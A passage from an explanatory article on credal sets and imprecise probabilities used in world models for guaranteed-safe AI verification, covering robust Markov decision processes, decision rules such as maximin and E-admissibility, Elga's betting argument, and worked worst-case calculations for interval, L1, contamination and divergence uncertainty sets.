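# Credal sets and imprecise probabilities in world models for AI safety verification

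## World models, safety proofs and sets of probability distributions

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, all of which are treated as possible. AI safety researchers use credal sets when they want to prove something about how an AI system will affect the world but do not know the exact probabilities involved. Such a proof starts from a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Suppose a delivery robot's world model gives a 1% chance that a braking command arrives late, but the true chance is 4%. A proof based on this model can be mathematically valid and still reach a false conclusion about the robot's braking. If the model instead includes every value from 1% to 4%, and the proof holds for all of them, then it also holds for the true value.

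However, the result can be no better than the worst distribution in the set allows, and finding that distribution takes work.

### The parts of a safety guarantee

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a proved upper limit on the chance of harm. They contrast this with testing, which can find failures but cannot rule them out. For example, a self-driving car's record of a million safe miles only shows that it was safe in the conditions of those miles. If human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the record may no longer indicate how safe the car is.

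The guarantee has three components. The world model predicts what would happen if the AI system gave a certain output. The safety specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable, often as a limit on the probability of failure. The verifier is an algorithm that computes or bounds how well the system meets the specification within the world model, ideally with a proof that outsiders can check. One of the paper's examples is a machine that synthesises DNA to order. The specification requires the machine to reject sequences useful for making pathogens or toxins, the world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the verifier has to show that the risk from a requested sequence stays below a conservative limit.

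The paper ranks verifiers by strength from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom. At level 9 the verifier produces a sound bound, meaning the true probability of failure, relative to the world model, is no larger than the number it outputs. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. According to the paper, strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Methods based on credal sets mostly aim at level 9.

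Two of their requirements for the world model lead to sets of distributions. First, it must handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which a probability can express, and Knightian uncertainty, where there is no good basis for choosing a single probability distribution. Second, it must cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them conservatively. An over-approximation includes everything that could really happen, even if it also includes some things that could not. For example, a model in which a pedestrian may step into the road at any moment over-approximates real pedestrians. A car that is safe in that model is also safe among real pedestrians, but a car that fails the check may or may not be dangerous in practice.

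Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this treatment for human behaviour in particular. They doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both highly accurate and open to inspection, since such a model would amount to a general artificial intelligence. They propose instead to list a set of possible behaviours for each person and have the verifier check every one. Their appendix likewise formally defines a world model as returning a set of probability distributions over what comes next, given a state and an action. A single distribution is a special case, where the set has one member, and they mention credal sets as another.

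Building such models for open environments is still a research problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and describes them as hard to build.

### Randomness and ignorance

A single toss of a fair coin is unpredictable, but we know how often it lands heads over many tosses. For a bent coin that nobody has tossed, that long-run frequency is unknown too. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) presents a small programming language that distinguishes these two kinds of uncertainty. One command flips a coin with a stated bias. Another flips a "Knightian" coin, whose unknown bias lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and the program's final answer preserves the uncertainty about that bias.

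The usual terms in philosophy are risk and ambiguity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), a prospect is risky if its outcomes have known probabilities, and ambiguous if the probabilities are unknown or only partly known.

The difference between knowing a failure rate and knowing only its range becomes clear over many trials. If a robot fails on exactly 2.5% of its trips, a thousand trips will produce about 25 failures, and the observed rate will get closer to 2.5% the longer the robot runs. If we know only that the rate is between 1% and 4%, the midpoint is still 2.5%, but 25 failures is no longer a safe forecast. The count may be near 10 or near 40. More trips will bring the observed rate closer to the true rate, which may not be 2.5%, so the error from a wrong guess won't average out the way chance variation does.

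A Bayesian can reasonably answer this by putting a probability distribution over the possible rates, which spreads out the forecast as it should. This works if there is some basis for the weights, such as records from a hundred similar robots. When there is none, people use a set of probability distributions instead, because the weights would be arbitrary and any average computed from them would depend on that arbitrary choice.

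It also matters whether the set represents a fixed but unknown fact. Engineers normally assume that it does, for example that a robot has a true failure rate and the set contains it. The statistician Peter Walley and the philosopher Isaac Levi, two founders of the theory, also cared about cases in which the evidence supports no single correct number. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) goes further by studying a learning problem in which an adversary may pick a new distribution from the set in every round, so there need not be one true distribution.

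### Credal sets, expectations and extreme points

Kosoy and Pathak define a credal set as a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that if two distributions P and Q belong to the set, so does every weighted average λP + (1 − λ)Q with λ between 0 and 1. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, so a quantity with finitely many possible values reaches its smallest and largest expected values, each at some distribution in the set.

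Let C be the credal set, f a quantity such as a cost, and E_P(f) the expected value of f under the distribution P. The lower expectation of f is the minimum of E_P(f) over all P in C, and the upper expectation is the maximum. If f equals 1 when an event happens and 0 when it does not, these become the lower and upper probabilities of the event.

In the earlier braking example, a late command has a lower probability of 0.01 and an upper probability of 0.04. The only other outcome, an on-time command, has a lower probability of 0.96 and an upper probability of 0.99. The upper probability of an event is always 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite, here 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. If a late command causes 500 euros in damage and an on-time one causes none, the expected cost lies between 5 and 20 euros.

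Those two figures required only two calculations, one with a probability of 0.01 and one with 0.04. These are the extreme points of the set, the distributions that are not weighted averages of other members. Every other member is a weighted average of these two. A probability of 0.02, for instance, is two thirds of 0.01 plus one third of 0.04. Expected value changes at a constant rate along the line between two distributions, so it is largest at one end and smallest at the other. A set with infinitely many members may therefore need only a few calculations.

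For the same reason, making the set convex changes neither the lower nor the upper expectation. If an engineer believes that the chance is either 0.01 or 0.04 and nothing in between, adding the values in between leaves both expectations the same.

With three or more outcomes, a list of lower and upper probabilities can omit information that the credal set contains. Liell-Cock and Staton use Daniel Ellsberg's urn as an example. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. Red has probability 1/3, while green and blue can each have any probability from 0 to 2/3. Adding the upper limits for green and blue gives 4/3, which is impossible, since the probability of "green or blue" is exactly 2/3. The separate ranges omit the fact that more green means less blue, which the credal set includes.

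### Markov decision processes and the probability of failure

The discussion so far has covered a single uncertain event, but an AI system acts many times, and each action changes the situation in which it acts next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines an MDP by a finite set of states S with a starting state, a finite set of actions A, a reward function, and a transition function P. The number P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′ if the system takes action a in state s. The reward function is not needed yet, because the failure probability does not depend on it.

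A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing an action given the current state or the history so far. The choice may be random. Once the policy is fixed, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a purely random process in which every event has a definite probability. If T is the set of states marked as unsafe, the failure probability, written Pr(π, P), is the probability of ever entering T. It depends on both the policy and the transition function.

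If the policy depends only on the current state, the failure probability can be calculated recursively. It is 1 for states in T and 0 for states from which the system can never reach T. For any other state, it is the average of the failure probabilities of the possible next states, weighted by the probability of moving to each one under the policy and the transition function.

All of this requires knowing P exactly. Suilen and colleagues say this is often prohibitive in practice, because people usually estimate transition probabilities from data, which introduces statistical error. A robust MDP replaces the single function P with an uncertainty set U of transition functions. In an interval MDP, the simplest kind, each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound. An imagined opponent called nature picks from U, and the rules for how it may pick need some care.

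Liell-Cock and Staton give an example in which a robot has to pass from a first point through a second to a third. Each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and the robot has time for only two moves, so both must succeed. The chance of arrival is 0.36 if each move has a 0.6 chance of success, and 0.81 if each has a 0.9 chance. If not arriving in time counts as failure, the failure probability therefore lies between 0.19 and 0.64.

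### A bound for every distribution

The basic claim of a robust safety proof is:

For every P in U, Pr(π, P) ≤ p.

Here p is the safety specification's limit on the probability of failure. A single policy, fixed in advance, must meet this limit under every transition function in the set. It is enough to show that the largest failure probability over the set is at most p.

A claim about the average is much weaker than a claim about every distribution in U. An analyst puts weights on the members of U and shows that the weighted average of the failure probabilities is at most p. Suppose the limit for the robot is 0.5. An analyst who treats every success rate between 0.6 and 0.9 as equally likely, separately for each move, gets an average of 0.75 per move. The chance of arrival is then 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, and the chance of failure is about 0.44. The robot meets the limit on average but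 not for every distribution, because the worst-case failure probability is 0.64. On a slippery floor where each move succeeds 60% of the time, the robot will fail on nearly two runs out of three.

A bound that holds for every member of the set also holds for every weighted average of the members, but a bound that holds for one weighted average may fail for some members. Requiring the bound to hold for every member can be needlessly strict. On a good floor the same robot fails only 19% of the time, yet a rule based on the worst case would still reject it. People disagree about how cautious a decision rule should be.

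One model can combine the two treatments. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a classical mixture, which gives each hypothesis a weight and averages, from a Knightian mixture, which pools the hypotheses without weights and takes the worst case. The accompanying software can nest one kind inside the other. The definition by Dalrymple and colleagues allows a single world model, a set of them or a distribution over them, so readers cannot tell from the words "guaranteed safe" alone which claim somebody has proved.

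Neither claim covers a world that lies outside the model. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) objects that a policy can pass the framework's verifier and still be catastrophic in reality if the whole class of world models is wrong. The paper also says the framework has no mechanism for dealing with such limits. That seems too strong, since the framework asks for Knightian uncertainty and over-approximation, both of which are meant to make the class wide enough. But the main objection still holds, because although widening the set makes it more likely to contain the truth, no calculation within the set can confirm that it does.

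Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate a version of this worry, that the world is too complex to model well enough. One of their answers is to include the chance of model error in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe in the model for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand and 100 steps, that is about 0.90. The formula is sound, but using it requires knowing one more probability, ε. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would be evidence that accurate world models are possible. That may be true, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form that no one can audit. Their last and most convincing reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least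 lets people inspect them.

### Origins

The idea that probabilities need not be exact numbers is old. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* leaves open whether he would have accepted the modern theory. From the 1970s, Isaac Levi represented a person's beliefs by a convex set of probability functions, which he called a credal set. He wanted the set to be convex because he thought someone undecided between two opinions should not rule out any compromise between them. Peter Walley's book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) developed a general theory and popularized the term "imprecise probability".

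Computer scientists began using sets of distributions when modelling systems. Suilen and colleagues trace robust MDPs back to interval Markov chains in formal verification and bounded-parameter MDPs in AI. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published the standard treatments of robust MDPs in 2005. In 2020, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author who writes as Diffractor, started from closed convex sets of distributions to build a theory of learning agents. The theory concerns an agent whose world is more complex than itself, so it can never hold a complete and correct hypothesis about that world. The agent can still learn that the world has some property, and a set of distributions can express that property without specifying everything else. Kosoy and Diffractor found that plain sets of distributions did not update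 properly on new observations, so they generalised them to "infradistributions". The UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), whose Safeguarded AI programme pursues the guaranteed safe approach, has since helped to fund this line of work, including *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025).

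## Deciding whether a set is needed and how to choose with it

Using a set of distributions takes more computation than using one and usually gives a weaker bound, so it needs a reason. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) gives two cases where a single probability is enough. If a biased coin has landed heads on 83% of several thousand tosses, our confidence in heads should be close to 83%. We know almost nothing about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but symmetry makes 50% the obvious answer. In Elga's third case, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Neither data nor symmetry tells us how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Many philosophers would answer with a range, say 10% to 80%, but Elga thinks they are wrong, for a reason explained below.

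A single probability may also not show how much evidence supports it. A coin that landed heads on 50 of 100 tosses and a coin that nobody has tossed may both get a probability of 0.5. Defenders of precise probabilities answer that the two beliefs respond differently to new data, a property the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls resiliency. If a Bayesian starts by treating every bias as equally likely, one more head moves the tested coin from 0.5 to about 0.505 and the untested coin from 0.5 to 0.67. A precise model therefore records the difference in evidence, but it gives no reason to prefer the tested coin for a single bet today.

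A set can be necessary even when the probability of each individual event is known. Suppose a robot's main brake and backup brake each fail on 1% of trips. Both fail on one trip in 10,000 if the failures are independent, but on one trip in 100 if the same fault always disables both. Without evidence about how the failures are related, the probability of a double failure can be anything from 0 to 1%, and an engineer who multiplies the two rates may underestimate the risk by a factor of 100.

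### Ellsberg's urn as a choice

Daniel Ellsberg's urn, used above to show how separate ranges lose information, comes from a problem about choice. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each of four bets pays 1 if it wins and 0 otherwise.

| Bet wins on | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
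| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, and also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both preferences. The first requires red to be more probable than black, and the second requires the opposite, because yellow is in both of its bets. Both preferences are consistent for someone who compares lower probabilities, which are 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

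How much this proves about people is uncertain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many experiments have found the pattern, but some suggest it is rarer than most writers assume. Some people may also suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn. The bounds in the table follow from what we know about the urn, so they don't depend on how people bet or what they suspect.

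### The axioms behind maximin

Comparing bets by their lower probabilities is a special case of maximin expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. For each action, the rule takes the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the credal set gives, and it recommends the action for which this number is highest:

choose a to maximise min over P in C of E_P[u(a)].

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which came out as a journal article in 1989, worked out what a person's preferences must look like for this rule to describe them. They proved that the rule fits, for some utility function and some closed convex set C, exactly when five axioms hold:

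- **Weak order.** The person can compare any two actions, and the preferences are transitive.
- **Continuity.** If f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse.
- **Monotonicity.** An action that is at least as good in every state of the world is at least as good overall.
- **Certainty independence.** Mixing two actions, in the same proportion, with the same sure outcome does not change which one is better.
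- **Uncertainty aversion.** If two actions are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

A sixth axiom, that the person is not indifferent between everything, makes the set C unique.

The urn shows why the list includes its last two axioms. A bet on black and a bet on yellow look equally good, and each has a lower probability of 0. If a fair coin decides which of the two colours to bet on, the chance of winning is half the probability of black plus half the probability of yellow. This is 1/3 whatever the urn contains, so the coin hedges the bet. Ordinary expected utility theory has a stronger independence axiom, which allows mixing with any action and so gives hedging no value. Under that axiom, the two bets should stay equally good when each is mixed half and half with the yellow bet. But mixing the black bet this way produces the hedge, with a guaranteed 1/3 chance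 of winning, while mixing the yellow bet with itself leaves it unchanged. Certainty independence avoids this conflict because it only allows mixing with sure outcomes, which cannot hedge anything.

The set C in this theorem comes from the person's preferences, not from evidence. A reckless person and a timid person can both satisfy the axioms with different sets. The theorem shows that maximin is a consistent way to choose, but it doesn't determine which distributions an engineer should include. Gilboa and Schmeidler also mention a reading in which C contains the possible distributions in a statistical problem. Maximin then becomes the minimax rule that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950. This reading is closer to how safety researchers use maximin.

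### Five rules and three actions

Maximin ranks all actions, even when we know almost nothing. Some other rules only remove the actions that are clearly worse and leave the rest unranked. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares three of these:

- **Maximality**, which Walley favoured, removes an action if some single alternative has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.
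- **E-admissibility**, from Levi, keeps an action only if it is the best one under at least one distribution.
- **Interval dominance** removes an action if its upper expectation is below the lower expectation of some alternative.

A fifth rule, minimax regret, goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. Regret in a single choice is the gap between the expected utility of the best action and that of the chosen one, under the same distribution. The rule recommends the action whose largest regret over the set is smallest. (Learning theory adds up regret over many rounds, which is a different use.)

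This case adapts a three-option example from *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues. A rescue robot is looking for a hiker missing in a valley. It has time to search either the north half or the south half, and it will find the hiker if it searches the correct one. It can instead call a helicopter, which has a 40% chance of finding the hiker, whichever half they are in. The evidence puts the probability that the hiker is in the north between 0.3 and 0.9.

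| Action | Success if P(north) = 0.3 | Success if P(north) = 0.9 | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search north | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Search south | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Call helicopter | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Maximin selects the helicopter, because its worst case is the best of the three. Minimax regret selects searching north, because that never falls more than 0.4 short of the best action, whereas the helicopter can fall 0.5 short if the hiker is very probably in the north. E-admissibility keeps both searches and removes the helicopter, because one of the two searches always has at least a 50% chance of success. Maximality keeps all three actions, because no single alternative beats any of them under every distribution, and interval dominance also keeps all three.

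Maximality and interval dominance give different results if we add a slower robot whose chance of success in the north is always 0.1 lower than the original's, and so lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The original robot is better under every distribution, so maximality removes the slower one. Interval dominance keeps it because its upper value of 0.8 is above every other action's lower value. But interval dominance takes less computation. Troffaes counts 2n lower or upper expectations for n actions, compared with n² − n for maximality, so 100 actions require 200 rather than 9,900. Every action that maximality keeps also survives interval dominance, so Troffaes suggests using interval dominance first as a fast filter.

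So far, only E-admissibility has ruled out the helicopter. If the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between north and south, it finds the hiker with probability 0.5 wherever the hiker is, which beats the helicopter under every distribution. Once the coin toss counts as an action, maximality also rules out the helicopter, and maximin selects the coin toss.

### Which rules suit a safety limit

Suppose the safety specification requires at least a 35% chance of finding the hiker, and the robot is not allowed to choose its action at random. Only the helicopter meets this requirement under every distribution. Under minimax regret, the robot searches north, where the chance of success may be as low as 30%. Regret measures how far an action falls short of the alternatives, so an action with low regret can still be unsafe. Maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance all allow the robot to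 search south, where the chance may be as low as 10%.

Maximin fits a safety limit better because both depend on each action's worst case over the set. If any action meets the limit for every distribution in the set, the maximin action does too. However, if the specification required 60%, no action would pass and maximin would still select one, so maximin alone is not a safety check.

The order of the steps matters too. According to Schervish and colleagues, Levi applied E-admissibility first and then turned to other considerations, such as how secure an action is. In the rescue example, this order discards the only action that meets the 35% limit before anyone considers security. An engineer with a fixed limit should apply the limit first. The engineer then no longer has to use maximin and can reasonably choose, from the actions that pass, the one with the best average performance.

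### Elga's two bets

Elga's case against sets of probabilities uses two bets on whether it will rain. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Someone offers you A and then immediately offers you B. You know this in advance, you care only about money, and you learn nothing about the weather in between. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is a mistake.

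A person with a precise probability of rain never makes the mistake of refusing both bets, because refusing A makes sense only if that probability is at least 60%, and refusing B only if it is at most 40%. If the probability can be anything from 10% to 80%, A's expected value ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and B's from −$7.50 to $10. Both bets are then optional under maximality, so a person may refuse one and then the other. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have precise probabilities.

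Elga considers several ways out. People could bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, here 45%. But someone who objects to a precise belief of 45% should also object to valuing a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45. Or the range could narrow after each choice, so that refusing A makes a person more confident of rain. That would change the belief without any new evidence about the weather. A third idea is to require that the second choice fit the first. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who has refused A and is now considering B. She cares only about money, and the money at stake is the same as if nobody had offered her A, so it is hard to see why her refusal should bind her.

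*Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012) acknowledges that the argument does not rule out maximin. A person who follows maximin and thinks ahead knows that if they accept A, they will also accept B, because adding B replaces a possible loss with a sure $5. If they refuse A, they will also refuse B and gain nothing. So they accept A. Without this foresight, they would judge each bet separately by its worst case and refuse both. Elga adds that maximin can require paying to avoid relevant information, a problem related to dilation, where an observation widens a range of probabilities.

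Other replies defend the more permissive rules. Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that any two goods are comparable, which seems too strong.

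Grilo (2026) endorsed the argument in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a forum post named after Elga's paper. One commenter answered that a person who knows both bets are coming can choose A, B, both or neither. "Both" beats "neither" whatever the weather, so the person can rule out "neither" without estimating the chance of rain. Grilo responded with objections that the AI model Claude had written on Elga's behalf. The main one was that the four-option view still leaves unexplained why someone who has already refused A must accept B, which is the same problem Sally raised.

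For a safety proof about a fixed policy, I think the commenter's view is the right one to apply.

Such a proof compares whole policies, and "refuse both" is worse than "accept both" under every distribution. The policy is not revised partway through, so Sally's problem never arises. The problem returns for a system that replans at each step and checks only the next action.

### Sharp edges and distributions over distributions

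If a single estimate of 45% is arbitrary, so are the endpoints of a range from 10% to 80%. The 2025 essay *Should you go with your best guess?*, which defends indeterminate beliefs, concedes that any exact boundary is somewhat arbitrary but argues that a range is still less arbitrary than a single number. Mahtani, in *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*, proposes dropping the set and treating the word "credence", meaning degree of belief, as vague. Similarly, a person's resting heart rate has no exact value to three decimal places, but it is certainly between 20 and 200 beats a minute.

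A verifier needs exact bounds on a probability, but a safety proof remains valid if those bounds are wider than the evidence requires. If the evidence supports a range from 0.12 to 0.7 and the engineer uses 0.1 to 0.8, safety becomes harder to prove, but a proof is still valid. There may be no single probability that is cautious for every action. In the rescue example, the worst-case probability is 0.3 for a northern search and 0.9 for a southern one.

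The main precise alternative to a credal set is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which puts a probability distribution over the unknown probability. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton makes fun of a friend who puts the chance of rain at 0.50496847. A commenter replied that 0.5 can be the average of a wide distribution, with half its weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and that the long decimal misleads because it suggests a very narrow distribution.

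A hierarchical model captures much of the uncertainty about the contents of Ellsberg's urn. Suppose every number of black balls from 0 to 60 is equally likely. The probability of black on one draw is then 1/3. The probability of black on two draws, putting the first ball back before the second, is about 0.149, compared with 0.111 for an urn known to hold 30 black balls. But for a single draw only the average number of black balls matters, so the model gives black the same probability as red. The credal set instead gives a range from 0 to 2/3 for one black ball and from 0 to 4/9 for two.

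Even "equally likely" is not a neutral weighting, because it depends on how we describe the problem. Chandler uses this point against precise models in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. Suppose all we know is that a robot moves at between 1 and 2 metres per second. If all speeds are equally likely, the chance that it moves slower than 1.5 metres per second is 1/2. Equivalently, the robot takes between 0.5 and 1 second to travel a metre. If all of those times are equally likely, that chance becomes 2/3.

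An engineer can still use a hierarchical model to check a safety limit by requiring the limit to hold for distributions that carry, say, 99% of the weight. Those distributions form a set, and the model assigns a 1% probability to the true distribution lying outside it.

### When every action looks catastrophic

Maximin distinguishes less between actions as the set gets wider. Under complete ignorance the set contains every distribution, and as Troffaes points out, maximin then ranks actions by their worst possible outcome, however unlikely. Suppose a crash costs a million euros. If one braking system has an upper crash probability of one in a million and another has one in a thousand, their worst-case expected costs are 1 euro and 1,000 euros, so maximin prefers the first. If we know nothing about either system, both have a worst-case expected cost of a million euros. Leaving the robot parked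 may rank no better, since it could block an ambulance.

Maximality fails in the opposite way, by allowing almost everything. *Should you go with your best guess?* discusses whether a pause in AI development would raise or lower the risk of human extinction. Someone who finds the answer indeterminate may stay undecided even if an open letter for a pause grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000, whereas the extra signatures could tip someone who was exactly balanced. The essay acknowledges that maximality then permits a very wide range of actions. It attributes this to trying to judge actions by all their consequences for everyone, and suggests choosing on other grounds, such as moral constraints.

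The usual reply to the objection about maximin is that evidence must bound the set. Engineers are rarely completely ignorant, and a completely open range of probabilities can stay completely open after new data, a problem called belief inertia. Evidence also includes more than past frequencies. We know that "black or yellow" has probability 2/3 in Ellsberg's urn before drawing a ball, and a mechanical speed limiter can rule out high-speed crashes before a robot's first trip.

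This reply is convincing for familiar failures but much less so for new kinds of catastrophe, where there are no records and the design may rule out very little. A narrow set would then produce a reassuring number that no evidence supports. With a set wide enough to reflect the missing evidence, the verifier approves no action, and the robot has to fall back on a default such as stopping. That default is useful only if there is evidence that it is safe.

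## Choosing the shape of the set

The shape of a credal set should depend on the kind of evidence available. Test data may give a separate range for each outcome's probability, while a simulator may give a whole distribution that is only roughly right. The shape affects both the worst case and how hard it is to find.

Most of the shapes can be illustrated with a robot that takes a single step and ends up normal, degraded or failed. Its chance of eventual failure, v, is then 0, 0.2 or 1 respectively. The engineer's best single estimate, the nominal distribution p₀, gives the three outcomes probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The nominal chance of failure is therefore 0.08 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.036. The worst case is the upper expectation of v, which is the largest value of Σₓ p(x)v(x) over all distributions p in the set.

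### Probability intervals

The simplest set puts a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) on each probability:

l(x) ≤ p(x) ≤ u(x) for every outcome x, with Σ p(x) = 1.

Setting a separate interval for each outcome's probability suits an engineer who knows roughly how likely each outcome is but not how the errors in those estimates are related. With a margin of 0.02 either way, the intervals are 0.88 to 0.92 for normal, 0.06 to 0.10 for degraded and 0 to 0.04 for failed.

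Suilen and colleagues give a greedy algorithm that finds the lowest expected reward over such a set. For the highest chance of failure, the sorting order is reversed:

1. Sort the outcomes from the highest later failure chance to the lowest: failed, degraded, normal.
2. Give each outcome its lower bound, here 0, 0.06 and 0.88. These add up to 0.94, so 0.06 remains to be spent.
3. Raise the worst outcome to its upper bound if enough remains. Failed goes up to 0.04, which leaves 0.02.
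4. Continue down the list until nothing remains. Degraded has room for another 0.04 but gets only 0.02, which takes it to 0.08. Normal stays at 0.88.

The worst case is 0.08 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.056. No other distribution in the set does worse, because raising the total would require moving probability from a better outcome to a worse one, and the bounds prevent every such move. The algorithm also avoids listing the set's extreme points, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024, *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*).

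The lower bounds of the intervals must add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, or the set is empty. *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki, 2008) also gives a condition for each bound to be reachable, meaning that some distribution in the set attains it. An upper bound of 0.20 on "failed" would not be reachable here, because the lower bounds on the other two outcomes add up to 0.94, which leaves at most 0.06.

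### L1 balls and contamination

An L1 ball puts a single error margin on the whole distribution:

Σ |p(x) − p₀(x)| ≤ d.

Half of this sum is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under p and p₀. With a radius d of 0.06, no event's probability differs from its nominal value by more than 0.03. Using this set means trusting the nominal distribution up to that error, without assuming which probabilities are wrong.

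Its worst case has a greedy algorithm too:

1. Sort the outcomes as before.
2. Add d/2 to the probability of the worst outcome, or less if this would take it above 1. Failed goes from 0.02 to 0.05.
3. The probabilities now add up to 1.03. Remove the excess from the best outcome, so normal drops to 0.87.
4. If the best outcome reaches 0 before the excess is gone, take the rest from the next best, and so on.

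The result is 0.08 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.066. Only half the radius goes to the worst outcome because the L1 sum counts both the probability added to that outcome and the probability removed from others.

A contamination set contains every mixture

p = (1 − ε)p₀ + εq,

where q can be any distribution at all. Here the nominal model is right except in a fraction ε of cases, in which anything may happen. The worst q puts everything on the worst outcome. With ε at 2%, the chance of failure is 0.98 × 0.036 + 0.02 × 1, or about 0.055.

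Every distribution in this set is within an L1 distance of 0.04 from the nominal one. The full L1 ball of that radius has a slightly higher worst case, 0.056, because all of the 0.02 added to failed can come from normal. Contamination scales down every nominal probability by 2%, including that of failed. If ε is 1, the contamination set represents complete ignorance.

*Nearly-Linear uncertainty measures* (2019) places contamination in the same family as the pari-mutuel model, which comes from horse betting. That model caps each event's probability at 1 + δ times its nominal value. With δ = 1, the worst case doubles the probabilities of both bad outcomes, to 0.16 and 0.04, which gives 0.072.

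### Divergence balls and their one-dimensional dual

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is small when samples from p would look much like samples from p₀. A KL ball of radius δ contains every p with

Σ p(x) log(p(x)/p₀(x)) ≤ δ.

Finding the worst p directly means searching over as many numbers as there are outcomes. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, use a known dual, an equivalent problem with only one unknown. They state it for the lowest reward. For the highest chance of failure it becomes

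minimise over λ > 0: λ log( Σ p₀(x) exp(v(x)/λ) ) + λδ.

λ sets the penalty for moving away from the nominal distribution. For a given λ, multiplying each p₀(x) by exp(v(x)/λ) and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the worst distribution. Outcomes with a higher later chance of failure are multiplied by a larger factor. In the example, a radius of 0.01 gives a best λ of about 1.3 and a worst-case failure probability of 0.0596. The worst distribution gives the three outcomes probabilities of about 0.868, 0.090 and 0.042.

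The dual is also convenient for a safety proof because every positive λ gives a valid upper bound. Setting λ to 1 without any search gives 0.0608, which is hardly worse. A verifier that stops the search early therefore still gets a valid bound, though a looser one.

KL is one of the φ-divergences, which have the form Σ p₀(x) φ(p(x)/p₀(x)), where φ is convex and φ(1) = 0. *Robust Phi-Divergence MDPs* (2022) shows that for several common choices of φ, the main step in finding the worst case also reduces to a one-variable problem that bisection, binary search or sorting can solve quickly. For the chi-square divergence, where φ(s) = (s − 1)², the worst case at a small radius r is just the nominal mean of v plus √r times its nominal standard deviation. Here the mean is 0.036 and the standard deviation is 0.148, so a radius of 0.01 gives 0.036 + 0.1 × 0.148, or about 0.051.

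### Wasserstein balls

Unlike the distances so far, the Wasserstein distance takes into account whether two outcomes resemble each other. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of decision problems over sets of distributions, explains it with two piles of sand. The work of reshaping one pile into the other is the amount of sand moved times the distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance is the least total work required. The ball contains every distribution whose Wasserstein distance from p₀ is at most r.

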